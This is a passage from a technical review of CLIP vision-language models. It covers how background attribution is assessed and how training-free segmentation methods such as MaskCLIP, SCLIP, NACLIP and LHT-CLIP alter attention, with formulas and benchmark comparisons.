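The meaning of CCI's weights depends on where it blocks attention, and *Concept Regions Matter* gives two accounts. According to the main text, Agarwal and colleagues block attention in every layer and head. According to the supplement, they block it only in the last transformer block, which saves most of the computation. In the landbird example, blocking attention to the lake in every layer would remove the lake's whole effect of 0.6. Blocking it only in the last layer would remove at most the 0.1 that comes directly from the lake patches, and the bird patches would still pass on the rest. In that case, CCI would share the main limitation of the patch-contribution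 map.

CCI did well in deletion and insertion tests. Deletion replaces the most important pixels with random noise, and insertion reveals them on a blank image. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, CCI's area under the accuracy curve was 0.181 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, and 0.418 for insertion (higher is better), compared with 0.384 for Grad-ECLIP. The tables for these tests do not include the patch-contribution map or LeGrad. The use of noise is also a weakness of the deletion test. Agarwal and colleagues themselves object to methods that fill regions with noise or black patches, because the explanation then depends on the filling.

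On misclassified Waterbirds images, they measured a mean background attention of 0.1639 for CCI and 0.0423 for the patch-contribution map. They conclude that CCI is better at diagnosing when CLIP relies on a misleading background.

The conclusion is plausible. CLIP is far less accurate on landbirds over water than over land, so the background must have caused many of the errors. A user could hardly tell this from a map that puts about 4% of its weight on the background.

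But the two numbers alone do not establish this. Nobody knows the correct value for these images, and a useless map that spread its weight evenly would score higher than both methods on any image that is mostly background. Reporting the same figure for correctly classified images would have helped, because a good diagnostic should put less weight on the background there, at least when the background pointed to the wrong class. A stronger test would replace the background of each misclassified image and check whether CLIP's errors disappear mainly in the images where the map had highlighted the background.

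It is also unclear which text the maps were computed for. A map for the correct class, "landbird", should highlight the bird even if the lake caused the error. For the patch-contribution method, the appropriate map would be the difference map for "waterbird" and "landbird", which Agarwal and colleagues do not mention using. If "mean background attention" is an average heatmap value rather than a share of the total, the figures also depend on how each method scales its maps.

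### How many errors the background causes

Agarwal and colleagues also used CCI to estimate how often the background causes CLIP's errors. They used GroundedSAM, which outlines objects named in a text, to separate the foreground from the background, then checked which of the two overlapped more with the CCI map for the predicted class. In ViT-B/16, the background accounted for 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a siamang and a chimpanzee, accounted for 46.6% and 60.4%.

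On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images in the easy half and 46.6% in the hard half, which is meant to have unusual backgrounds. CCI attributed 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors to the background, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all the images in each half. These errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two halves. This fits the earlier finding that deleting place heads lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal.

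The method may undercount errors caused by the background, though. CLIP could recognise an ape by its body, then pick the wrong one of two similar species because of the forest behind it. The map would mostly highlight the animal, so the error would count as a confusion between similar classes.

Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, COVAR, can be used to check the estimate. They took 50 ImageNet images from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds. ViT-B/16 was correct on 52.2% of the edited images, an average drop of 23.78 from the originals. The drop could be in percentage points or relative, but either way between a third and a half of the errors on the edited images appeared with the new backgrounds. CCI attributed only 15.6% of the errors to the background.

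A likely reason for the difference is that many of the original backgrounds had helped CLIP. When an ice bear moves from snow to a living room, CLIP loses evidence for "ice bear" and may choose a similar animal. A heatmap for the predicted class can only highlight evidence still in the image, so it does not show the missing snow. Damage to the objects during editing could also explain part of the difference, but this is less likely, because people rated how well the objects had survived at 4.86 out of 5 on average.

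## Rewriting CLIP's last attention layer for segmentation

Open-vocabulary segmentation labels every pixel of an image with one class from a list that the user writes as free text, whereas each mask described so far is for a single object that the user names. The methods in this section are training-free, meaning they leave CLIP's learned weights unchanged, and they mainly change how the last layer of the image encoder applies those weights.

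They work with the patch outputs, the final states of the patches' own tokens, which CLIP normally discards. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Run the image encoder, then normalise and project each patch output as CLIP does with the class token.
2. Put each class name into a sentence and compute its text embedding.
3. Compare every patch output with every text embedding by cosine similarity.
4. Give each patch the class with the highest similarity, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

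If $o_i$ is the projected output of patch $i$ and $t_c$ the text embedding of class $c$, the label is

$$\mathrm{label}(i)=\arg\max_c\;\frac{\langle o_i,t_c\rangle}{\|o_i\|\,\|t_c\|}$$

Segmentation depends only on how the classes rank at each patch. Subtracting an average heatmap, a step in making the previous section's masks, would not change the segmentation, because it lowers every class score at a patch by the same amount. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) omits a similar subtraction from its segmentation method for this reason.

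An alternative is to train a network on labelled masks, but such networks tend to fail on classes without labels. In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) trained one on 15 of the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, with CLIP's text embeddings as its classifier. Its mIoU was 83.4% on those 15 classes and 3.7% on the other five. Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder for segmentation also gave them unsatisfactory results on unseen classes.

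### Why plain CLIP puts objects in the wrong place

The recipe works badly with an unmodified CLIP. *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) reports an mIoU of 3.1% on ADE20K and 5.7% on COCO-Stuff, two collections of densely labelled photographs. Networks trained on labelled masks often reach about 40% on both. In one example, CLIP was given a picture of a flamingo and ten class names, some for things not in the picture. It correctly recognised that the picture contained a flamingo and water, but labelled the water as flamingo and the flamingo as water.

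One cause is that training compares only the class token with captions. In the last layer, the class token attends to the patch tokens as they enter the layer, so the layer's changes to the patch tokens never affect the training loss. Training does shape the patches' keys and values in that layer, because the class token uses them. But the only query it shapes is the class token's, as Zhou and colleagues point out for the convolutional versions of CLIP, whose last layer works similarly. The same matrix produces the patches' queries, though training fitted it only to the class token.

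Wang and colleagues plotted the resulting attention for individual patches and found that each patch attends to a wide range of positions, and that patches in different places often attend to the same ones. Shao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, trace this to a few "global" patches that emerge in the deeper layers. The class token and every other patch attend strongly to them. A patch's attention weights add up to 1, so this leaves little attention for other patches that show the same object.

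Li and colleagues subtracted a class's average score elsewhere in the image from its average score on its object, which gives a difference between −100 and 100. For plain CLIP, the difference was negative in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, and was −16.7 for ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context. Patch outputs, unlike patch contributions, therefore tend to match an object's name better where the object is absent.

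### Eight benchmarks and the choices that move the scores

Papers on training-free segmentation usually report mIoU on eight benchmarks, here averaging the overlap over all of a benchmark's classes. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of common objects, with an average of 1.5 per image. PASCAL Context has 59 classes and about five per image, and ADE20K has 150 classes and about ten per image. COCO-Object covers 80 kinds of object, COCO-Stuff adds 91 classes such as grass and clouds, and Cityscapes consists of street scenes. VOC and Context each count as two benchmarks, one with an extra background class and one without. COCO-Object always includes a background class.

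Plain CLIP reaches 49.1% on VOC without the background class and 18.6% with it, because the background has no common appearance that a text could describe. *CLIP-DINOiser* mentions one solution, which is to add the word "background" to the class names. Zhou and colleagues list things that might appear behind the object and merge them into one class. In *Grounding Everything*, Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023) label a patch as background if its scores for the named classes are all below a fixed threshold.

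Papers also differ in image size and cropping. Wang and colleagues shrink each image until its shorter side has 336 pixels, then move a 224 by 224 pixel window over it in steps of 112. Earlier papers used a shorter side of 448 pixels, a 448 by 448 window and steps of 224. The change raised Wang and colleagues' score on Context by about 0.2 points. Without a window, CLIP can process a larger image only if its position vectors are stretched to fit, as Bousselham and colleagues do.

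The text inputs also affect segmentation accuracy. Zhou and colleagues average the embeddings of 85 sentences for each class, such as "there is a {class name} in the scene", while Bousselham and colleagues use a single sentence. Long class lists reduce accuracy because most of the classes are absent from any one image. When Zhou and colleagues removed every class whose confidence stayed below 0.5 across the whole image, their mIoU on Context rose from 21.7% to 23.1%.

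Some methods also clean up the finished masks. Pixel-adaptive mask refinement, for example, makes neighbouring pixels that look similar more likely to share a label. Wang and colleagues object to using such steps by default, because they think a segmentation model should be able to produce coherent regions itself.

Together, these choices can change a method's score by several points. Three papers report 21.7%, 23.8% and 26.4% for MaskCLIP with the same ViT-B/16 on the 59 classes of Context. A lead of two or three points across papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

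### One formula for the last layer

Let $z_i$ be the token of patch $i$ as it enters the last layer and $\hat z_i$ the same token after normalisation. Leaving out the final normalisation and writing only one attention head, the projected patch output is

$$o_i=P\Big(r\,z_i+\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{VO}\,\hat z_j+f\,\mathrm{MLP}_i\Big),\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}(S)$$

The first term is the residual connection, the second is attention, and the third is the output of the MLP block, which segmentation papers usually call the feed-forward block. The switches $r$ and $f$ are 1 in plain CLIP. The matrix $S$ holds a score for every pair of patches. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the row's total, so each row of $A$ sums to 1.

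In plain CLIP, $S_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, where $q_i$ is the query of patch $i$, $k_j$ the key of patch $j$ and $d$ their length in numbers. Self-self attention compares vectors of the same kind instead, such as keys with keys. The scaling of the scores is left out of this table:

| Method | Attention | Residual connection | MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | $q_i\cdot k_j$ | Kept | Kept |
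| MaskCLIP | Each patch attends only to itself | Kept | Dropped |
| CLIP Surgery | $v_i\cdot v_j$, in several layers | Kept | Dropped |
| GEM | Queries, keys and values, each with itself, in several layers | Kept | Dropped |
| SCLIP | $\mathrm{softmax}(q_i\cdot q_j)+\mathrm{softmax}(k_i\cdot k_j)$ | Kept | Kept |
| ClearCLIP | Self-self | Dropped | Dropped |
| NACLIP | $k_i\cdot k_j$ plus a bonus for nearby patches | Dropped | Dropped |

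### A worked example with three patches

Suppose an image has three patches: a cat's face, the cat's back and the sofa under it. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out the residual connection, the MLP block and the factor $\sqrt d$. Each patch has a key with two numbers, and the last two columns give its value vector's scores for the two class names.

| Patch | Key | "cat" | "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
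| Cat's face | (2, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cat's back | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sofa | (0, 2) | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The cat's back scores slightly higher for "sofa", perhaps because plain fur looks like upholstery.

For ordinary attention, suppose that all three patches have the same query, (0, 1). Its dot products with the three keys are 0, 0.5 and 2, and softmax turns them into the weights 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Every patch then attends mostly to the sofa. With identity attention, each patch has a weight of 1 on itself. Self-self attention between keys gives the cat's back the scores 3, 2.5 and 1. The three attention matrices are

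$$A_{\text{ordinary}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.16&0.74\\0.10&0.16&0.74\\0.10&0.16&0.74\end{pmatrix}\quad A_{\text{identity}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad A_{\text{self-self}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.27&0.01\\0.57&0.35&0.08\\0.02&0.05&0.94\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each row by the value scores gives every patch its scores for "cat" and "sofa":

| Patch | Ordinary | Identity | Self-self |
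|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 0.23 / 0.68: sofa (wrong) | 0.90 / 0.10: cat | 0.76 / 0.22: cat |
| Cat's back | 0.23 / 0.68: sofa (wrong) | 0.40 / 0.50: sofa (wrong) | 0.66 / 0.29: cat |
| Sofa | 0.23 / 0.68: sofa | 0.10 / 0.80: sofa | 0.13 / 0.77: sofa |

Ordinary attention gives all three patches the same label. Identity attention corrects the face patch but labels the back patch using only its own ambiguous evidence. Self-self attention corrects the back patch because its key resembles that of the face patch, which has much clearer evidence for "cat".

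This works only if patches with similar keys show the same object and no key is much longer than the others. If the sofa's key were (0, 8) instead of (0, 2), its score with the cat's back would rise from 1 to 4. The back would then put 63% of its attention on the sofa and would again be labeled "sofa".

### MaskCLIP: each patch keeps its own value

Zhou and colleagues' MaskCLIP replaces the attention matrix in CLIP's last layer with the identity. Because the class token's output matches text well and is a weighted sum of the patches' transformed value vectors, Zhou and colleagues infer that each of these vectors must already describe its own part of the image in terms that fit the text embeddings. Patch contributions come from the same kind of vector.

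For ViT-B/16, identity attention raised mIoU from 9.0% to 21.7% on Context and from 4.3% to 12.5% on COCO-Stuff. Zhou and colleagues then averaged the class predictions of patches with similar keys, which is close to self-self attention. This raised mIoU on Context to 23.9%, and to 25.5% when they also removed classes that seemed absent. The averaged predictions were smoother, but a few classes often dominated, and in one image every pixel was labeled "horse".

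Wang and colleagues attribute MaskCLIP's noisy masks to the identity matrix. A patch that can use only its own value, like the one on the cat's back in the example, may depend too much on low-level features.

### Self-self attention: CLIP Surgery, GEM and SCLIP

In CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues compute attention by comparing values with values. They argue that ordinary attention connects unrelated regions because three different matrices produce the queries, keys and values, and training included no local supervision to align them. When values are compared with values, each patch should match itself best and similar patches next. They also remove the MLP blocks, because the last block's output for the class token had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the text embeddings of the correct classes, well below the average for wrong classes.

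Li and colleagues measured each change by the difference in score between an object and its surroundings. Changing only the last layer's attention raised this difference from −16.7 to 29.1. Making the same change in several layers gave a difference of only −7.7, because each changed layer passed unfamiliar tokens to the next. To avoid this, they kept the original layers as they were and added a second path, starting at layer 7, that sums the value-value attention computed from the original layers' tokens. This raised the difference to 32.3, and dropping the MLP blocks raised it to 34.3. Most of the improvement came from changing the last layer's attention.

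GEM, the Grounding Everything Module by Bousselham and colleagues, keeps the second path and uses queries, keys and values. For each of the three, it scales the vectors to length 1, applies self-self attention one or more times to make similar vectors more alike, and uses the result to average the values. The published formula then divides the sum of the three outputs by 2, while *VideoGEM*, a later extension to video, describes an average of the three. The difference matters when reimplementing GEM because the combined output is added to a residual connection.

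Bousselham and colleagues explain self-self attention as clustering. Each token becomes a weighted average of similar tokens, so the tokens of one object move towards a common centre. They confirmed this on 20 random vectors, where more repetitions and a higher softmax temperature (which spreads the weights more evenly) gave fewer and larger clusters. Their second argument is that CLIP's matrices shrink the distances between tokens, to at most about 51% of their original size for values, 63% for keys and 66% for queries. This is less convincing because GEM scales all vectors to length 1 before comparing them, which cancels any overall shrinkage.

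Which vectors GEM compares makes little difference, as their tests show (mIoU in per cent):

| Vectors compared | VOC | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| Values | 41.9 | 30.5 |
| Keys | 43.9 | 31.0 |
| Queries | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| Values, scaled, with adapted temperature | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| Keys, scaled, with adapted temperature | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| Queries, scaled, with adapted temperature | 44.7 | 31.5 |
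| All three, scaled, with adapted temperature | 45.1 | 32.3 |

Repeating the attention in GEM added about one point on VOC and less on Context. Bousselham and colleagues say they fixed the number of repetitions at one, but their headline VOC score of 46.2% matches their result for two repetitions. With one repetition, GEM reached 45.5%.

SCLIP, by Wang and colleagues, changes only the attention in the last layer. It adds a softmax over query-query scores to a softmax over key-key scores, so each patch's attention weights sum to 2 instead of 1. This makes attention contribute more relative to the residual connection. Wang and colleagues expect each patch to still attend strongly to itself, as in MaskCLIP, while also collecting information from other patches of the same object.

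They also found that the matrices used for the comparison hardly matter, since an ensemble of randomly initialised matrices gave results close to those with CLIP's own. Together with GEM's results, this suggests that the queries and keys encode no special information about object boundaries. The tokens that enter the last layer must already be more similar within an object than between objects, and almost any way of comparing tokens reveals this.

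### Dropping two blocks and favouring neighbours: ClearCLIP and NACLIP

ClearCLIP (2024) uses self-self attention and also drops the residual connection and the MLP block from the last layer. ClearCLIP attributes the noise in CLIP's segmentations mainly to the residual connection.

NACLIP, by Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, drops the same two parts for somewhat different reasons. They argue that training fitted the MLP block to image-level tasks, and that the residual connection gives too much weight to the previous layer once the attention has changed. They compare keys with keys because they take a patch's key to represent what the patch is, and its query what it looks for. Their own addition is a bonus for nearby patches:

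$$S_{ij}=\frac{k_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+\exp\Big(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Distance is measured in patches on the grid, and $\sigma$ is 5. The bonus is 1 for the patch itself, 0.61 for a patch five steps away and 0.14 for one ten steps away. Hajimiri and colleagues chose $\sigma$ in advance from the number of patches that would get a sizeable bonus, since a training-free method should not need labelled images for tuning. Their later tests with other values gave similar scores.

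NACLIP adds the bonus because adjacent patches usually show the same thing. Hajimiri and colleagues found that SCLIP's attention often differed sharply between neighbouring patches of one object. They also note that SCLIP does not scale its vectors to equal length, so a patch with an unusually long key can draw attention from all the others, as the sofa did in the modified example. But NACLIP does not scale its keys either, and a bonus of at most 1 cannot offset a very long key.

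### Scores under one protocol

Hajimiri and colleagues followed SCLIP's evaluation protocol and compared four of these versions of ViT-B/16. The column "Two parts dropped" is plain CLIP with its ordinary attention but without the last layer's residual connection and MLP block. All figures are mIoU in per cent, without mask refinement:

| Benchmark | Plain CLIP | Two parts dropped | MaskCLIP | SCLIP | NACLIP |
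|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC with background | 18.6 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Context with background | 7.8 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| COCO-Object | 6.5 | 23.2 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| VOC | 49.1 | 81.4 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Cityscapes | 6.7 | 20.2 | 24.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Context | 11.2 | 24.9 | 26.4 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| ADE20K | 3.2 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| COCO-Stuff | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
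| Average | 13.6 | 29.7 | 30.3 | 38.2 | 39.4 |

NACLIP beats SCLIP on six of the eight benchmarks, by 1.2 points on average. Mask refinement makes a larger difference than the choice of method, raising SCLIP's average to 40.1% and NACLIP's to 42.5%.

Removing two parts of the layer while leaving its attention unchanged more than doubles plain CLIP's average, bringing it within a point of MaskCLIP's. This version has the best result in the table on VOC without a background class. VOC images contain few classes, so a model can score well there by identifying the main object, even if it places the boundary badly. On Cityscapes, where many classes appear side by side, this version reaches only 20.2%, compared with 35.5% for NACLIP. The attention therefore accounts for only part of plain CLIP's failure.

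Hajimiri and colleagues' other tests support this. They changed only the attention and kept the residual connection and the MLP block:

| Last layer | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 13.6 |
| Bonus for nearby patches, no comparison of patches | 25.9 |
| Key-key attention | 25.4 |
| Key-key attention and bonus | 27.9 |
| Ordinary attention, residual connection and MLP block dropped | 29.7 |
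| NACLIP (all changes) | 39.4 |

Changing the attention alone adds 14.3 points, and dropping the two parts alone adds 16.1. Together they add 25.8, so their effects overlap only slightly.

The second row of the table is surprising because this version ignores the content of the patches. Its attention is also spread almost evenly over the image. By the formula, a patch in the middle of a 14 by 14 grid gives about 0.8% of its attention to itself and 0.3% to the farthest corner. This adds nearly the same vector to every patch, so the differences between patches must come mainly from the residual connection. The gain of 12.3 points therefore probably comes from removing CLIP's ordinary attention, not from attending to neighbours. In the full method, the bonus is added to scores that already reflect content, and its effect is harder to judge. With the other two parts in place, it raised the score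 of key-key attention by 2.5 points.

SCLIP also keeps the residual connection and the MLP block, but it scores 38.2%, compared with 25.4% for key-key attention alone. The doubled attention weights may explain part of the gap, since they make the residual connection count for less. Hajimiri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### CLIP Surgery and GEM in the same comparison

The larger table omits the two methods with a second path because Hajimiri and colleagues copied their scores from papers that used other protocols. They also listed CLIP Surgery's 30.5% on Context as a score with a background class, but Bousselham and colleagues had measured it without one. Bousselham and colleagues' own runs with ViT-B/16 give a fairer comparison. The last column is the point-based mIoU on OpenImagesV7, where each method receives only the names of classes present in the image.

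| Method | VOC with background | Context | ADE20K | OpenImagesV7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 27.6 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 42.0 |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 50.9 |

The methods rank in the same order on all four datasets, and the gap between MaskCLIP and the self-self methods is about as large as in the SCLIP protocol. GEM seems to trail SCLIP by 13 points on VOC with background, but by less than two on Context without background. The different treatment of the background probably explains most of the 13-point gap.

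On OpenImagesV7, the training-free methods also beat networks trained for segmentation, such as SegCLIP (32.1%) and GroupViT (36.5%). Bousselham and colleagues suggest that training on a smaller, cleaner dataset reduces the range of things a network can name. The rewritten layers slow CLIP only slightly, from 42 images per second to 37 with GEM.

### Larger models do worse

ViT-L/14 had the heads that were easiest to edit in the earlier sections, but the smaller ViT-B/16 is better for segmentation with every method. Replacing ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 lowers GEM's mIoU from 46.2% to 44.6% on VOC and from 32.6% to 28.6% on Context. Hajimiri and colleagues averaged results on VOC with background and Context without it, and found that the same change lowered SCLIP from 48.9% to 36.4% and NACLIP from 51.3% to 47.2%. The SCLIP and NACLIP figures include mask refinement and GEM's do not, which partly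 explains why NACLIP leads GEM by more than ten points in that comparison.

None of the papers explains the drop. Larger models may rely more on the "global" patches that Shao and colleagues describe, and self-self attention does not remove the information that earlier layers have mixed into the patch tokens.

A later paper, *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025), argues that methods which rearrange only the final layer inherit a bias towards the whole image from the layers before it. It reports better scores on the eight benchmarks by changing layers, heads and tokens. The scores in this section therefore show how much the last layer matters, but they don't show how well training-free segmentation now works. *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*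 (Wang, Yan and Kang, 2025) argues, by contrast, that last-layer edits weaken CLIP's ability to use the context of the whole image. Its method adds some attention from earlier layers back to query-query attention.

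## Using earlier layers, selected heads and other encoders for segmentation

To find out how much the earlier layers limit segmentation, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu measured how well each layer separates patches of different classes. They then designed LHT-CLIP, which also edits CLIP before its last layer.

They took 1,000 training images from each of four labelled datasets and compared pairs of patches at every layer. Tokens from two patches of the same class should be more similar than tokens from two patches of different classes. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which they call visual discriminability. It is the probability that a random same-class pair has a higher cosine similarity than a random different-class pair, so 0.5 is chance. They also passed each layer's tokens directly through the last layer's value projection and counted how many patches then matched the right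 class name.

Patches from different classes become easier to separate in the early layers, then much harder near the end. This decline spans the two layers before the final one in ViT-B/16 and the seven before it in ViT-L/14. In those layers, the patches' match with class names still improves, but only slightly. The longer decline in ViT-L/14 may be why it segments worse than ViT-B/16 with last-layer methods. In the second-to-last layer, the separability measure on PASCAL VOC is 0.756 for ViT-B/16 and 0.708 for ViT-L/14.

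Some of the late layers can be skipped for segmentation. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu fed the output of ViT-L/14's layer 19 straight into layer 24 and got an average mIoU of 40.8% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 34.9% for ClearCLIP, which uses all the layers. Their version also included two other edits, so the skip itself may not explain the gain.

In *CorrCLIPv2*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used true labels to control which patches could attend to each other in the last layer. Segmentation was best when patches attended only to patches of their own class. Adding patches from other classes lowered the score, even when they were the most similar ones. This restriction works only in the last layer, because earlier layers need the whole image to recognise anything. CLIP may therefore still represent a cat in a dark cage as something close to "fence". When Zhang and colleagues averaged each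 object's features with those of other objects of the same class, mIoU rose by 31.2 points on Context. This averaging also needs true labels, so the gain shows how much removing the influence of the surroundings could help, not what a usable method achieves.

### Attention from the middle layers

One remedy is to use attention patterns from layers where patches still attend to their own object. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *ResCLIP*, plotted CLIP's ordinary query-key attention for every layer. In earlier layers, unlike the last, a patch on a cat attends to other parts of the cat. ResCLIP averages the query-key attention of layers $s$ to $e$ and mixes it with self-self attention in the last layer:

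$$A=(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{self-self}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{l=s}^{e}A^{l}_{qk}$$

The value vectors still come from the last layer, so the earlier layers only affect which patches share information.

*ITACLIP* (Aydın, Çırpar and colleagues, 2024) also uses the middle layers, but with SCLIP's query-query and key-key attention instead of ordinary query-key attention. It averages the maps of several middle layers, then averages the result with the last layer's map. With this formula, the last layer's map was the most informative, and the early layers' maps mostly highlighted the patch itself. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the last layer was uninformative, because their finding concerned query-key attention.

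Using middle layers seems to add one to three percentage points. In Zhou, Jiang and Zhu's comparison, ResCLIP without its second component averaged 40.6% with ViT-B/16, compared with 39.1% to 39.4% for SCLIP, ClearCLIP and NACLIP. With ViT-L/14, it reached 38.1%, compared with 36.5% for NACLIP and 34.9% for ClearCLIP.

On five benchmarks, with mask refinement, ITACLIP averages 42.1% and NACLIP averages 39.9%. This gain is harder to attribute because ITACLIP also feeds altered copies of each image through CLIP and uses a language model to write a synonym and a definition for every class name. For each dataset, Aydın and colleagues use synonyms or definitions, whichever segment better.

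LHT-CLIP changes the late layers by multiplying the existing token by 1.1 and the block's output by 0.9 at each attention and MLP block. It does this in layers 10 and 11 of ViT-B/16 and layers 17 to 23 of ViT-L/14. Each layer has two blocks, so in ViT-L/14 the content from before layer 17 grows by a factor of $1.1^{14}\approx 3.8$, while the last block before the final layer adds only 0.9 times its usual output. A stronger setting of 1.2 and 0.8 gave lower scores in both models.

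### Outlier patches

The "global" patches that Shao and colleagues found, which attract attention from everywhere in the image, are easy to recognise by their tokens. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu report that these outlier tokens have very large values in a few channels and small values in the rest. They measure this with the Hoyer score,

$$\mathcal H(x)=\frac{\sqrt D-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt D-1}$$

where $D$ is the number of channels, $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ is the length of the vector. A token with equal values in all channels scores 0, and one with a single non-zero channel scores 1. With four channels, (2, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.11 and (6, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.56.

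The outlier tokens appear in the middle layers and stay at the same positions in later layers. Their similarity to the class token grows with depth, which fits the idea that they collect information about the whole image. They are also nearly identical to each other, with cosine similarities above 0.98 across positions, layers and images. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu conclude that they mostly act as a constant offset that helps match images with text. On either interpretation, they carry little information about the image patches at their positions.

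LHT-CLIP replaces every token with a Hoyer score above 0.5 (0.4 in ViT-L/14) with the average of the normal tokens among its eight neighbours. It does this only in the second-to-last layer. Replacing the tokens earlier lowered the segmentation score, presumably because later layers depend on the offset. In ViT-B/16, any threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 gives the same average mIoU. At 0.2, the method also replaces many normal tokens, and average mIoU falls to 1.2%.

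Shao and colleagues' method, CLIPtrase, clusters the same "global" patches. According to Yang and colleagues, it does this using a weighted average of self-self attention. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of published results, CLIPtrase has the highest COCO-Object score of all methods that use only CLIP (44.8%), but it scores just 21.1% on Cityscapes, where NACLIP scores 38.3%.

### Ten heads out of 144

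LHT-CLIP's third edit applies the same measure of discriminability to individual heads. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu compute it from each head's output at the patches, average it over Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, and rank the heads. They keep the top ten of the 144 heads in ViT-B/16 and the top 30 of the 384 in ViT-L/14, leaving out heads in the final layer.

They then average the outputs of the chosen heads and compute the cosine similarity between every two patches. They set similarities below 0.7 to zero and use the rest as weights, replacing each patch token that enters the last layer with a weighted average of the tokens for similar patches. The chosen heads thus provide a rough mask of each object, while the content still comes from CLIP's full tokens.

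The 30 heads selected for segmentation in ViT-L/14 are all in layer 16 or earlier. The heads that people delete to remove spurious cues are all in the last four layers, so the two kinds of edit have no layers in common in this model. Heads that separate objects well add almost nothing directly to the image embedding, so analysing only direct contributions would miss them.

The table gives the average mIoU in per cent over four benchmarks (Context with and without a background class, COCO-Stuff and ADE20K). The baseline is SCLIP without the last layer's residual connection and MLP block.

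| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Outlier tokens replaced | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| Late layers weakened | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Selected heads | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| All three | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Selecting heads, with no other edit, adds 0.9 points in ViT-B/16 and 3.5 in ViT-L/14, more than any other single edit in either model. The exact selection is not critical. In ViT-L/14, one head gives 27.5% and 100 heads give 28.4%. In ViT-B/16, using all the heads of the best layer gives 28.0%, 0.4 points less than the best ten heads.

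With all three edits, the choice of last-layer attention hardly matters. On the eight benchmarks, LHT-CLIP raises SCLIP, ClearCLIP and ResCLIP to between 42.4% and 42.8% in ViT-B/16. In ViT-L/14, it raises ClearCLIP, NACLIP and ResCLIP from between 34.9% and 38.1% to 42.7% or 42.9%, so the larger model also no longer does worse than the smaller one. The edits reduce speed from 13.9 to 8.2 images per second.

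LHT-CLIP changes no weights, but it needs images with labelled pixels to rank the heads. Those images come from the training sets of Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, which also supply most of the benchmarks. VOC and Cityscapes are a fairer test because they weren't used for the ranking, and the method works about as well on them. For example, it raises SCLIP from 59.7% to 64.8% on VOC with background and from 32.3% to 36.1% on Cityscapes.

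The earlier-layer edits also transfer better to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that builds its image embedding with an extra attention layer. ClearCLIP's changes to the final transformer layer lower SigLIP's average score on five benchmarks from 22.1% to 2.3%, whereas LHT-CLIP raises it to 26.9%.

### Feeding the predicted labels back

The attention in the last layer does not use the class names, although the predicted classes contain information about which patches belong together. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, send this information back:

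1. Run the last layer with its initial attention $A$ and compute each patch's scores for all class names.
2. Compute the scores again with every patch attending equally to all patches, and subtract them. This isolates the effect of the attention pattern. Softmax then turns each patch's remaining scores into probabilities.
3. Compare the probabilities of patches $i$ and $j$ by their Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{ij}$, which is 0 for identical distributions, and turn it into a similarity $S_{ij}=1/(1+D_{ij})$.
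4. For each patch, apply softmax to its similarities and keep the most similar patches until their weights add up to 45%. Replace each kept similarity with $S_{ij}\,e^{2S_{ij}}$, and apply softmax again to get the feedback attention $F$.
5. Replace $A$ in the last layer with $(FA+AF+F)/3$ and compute the final labels.

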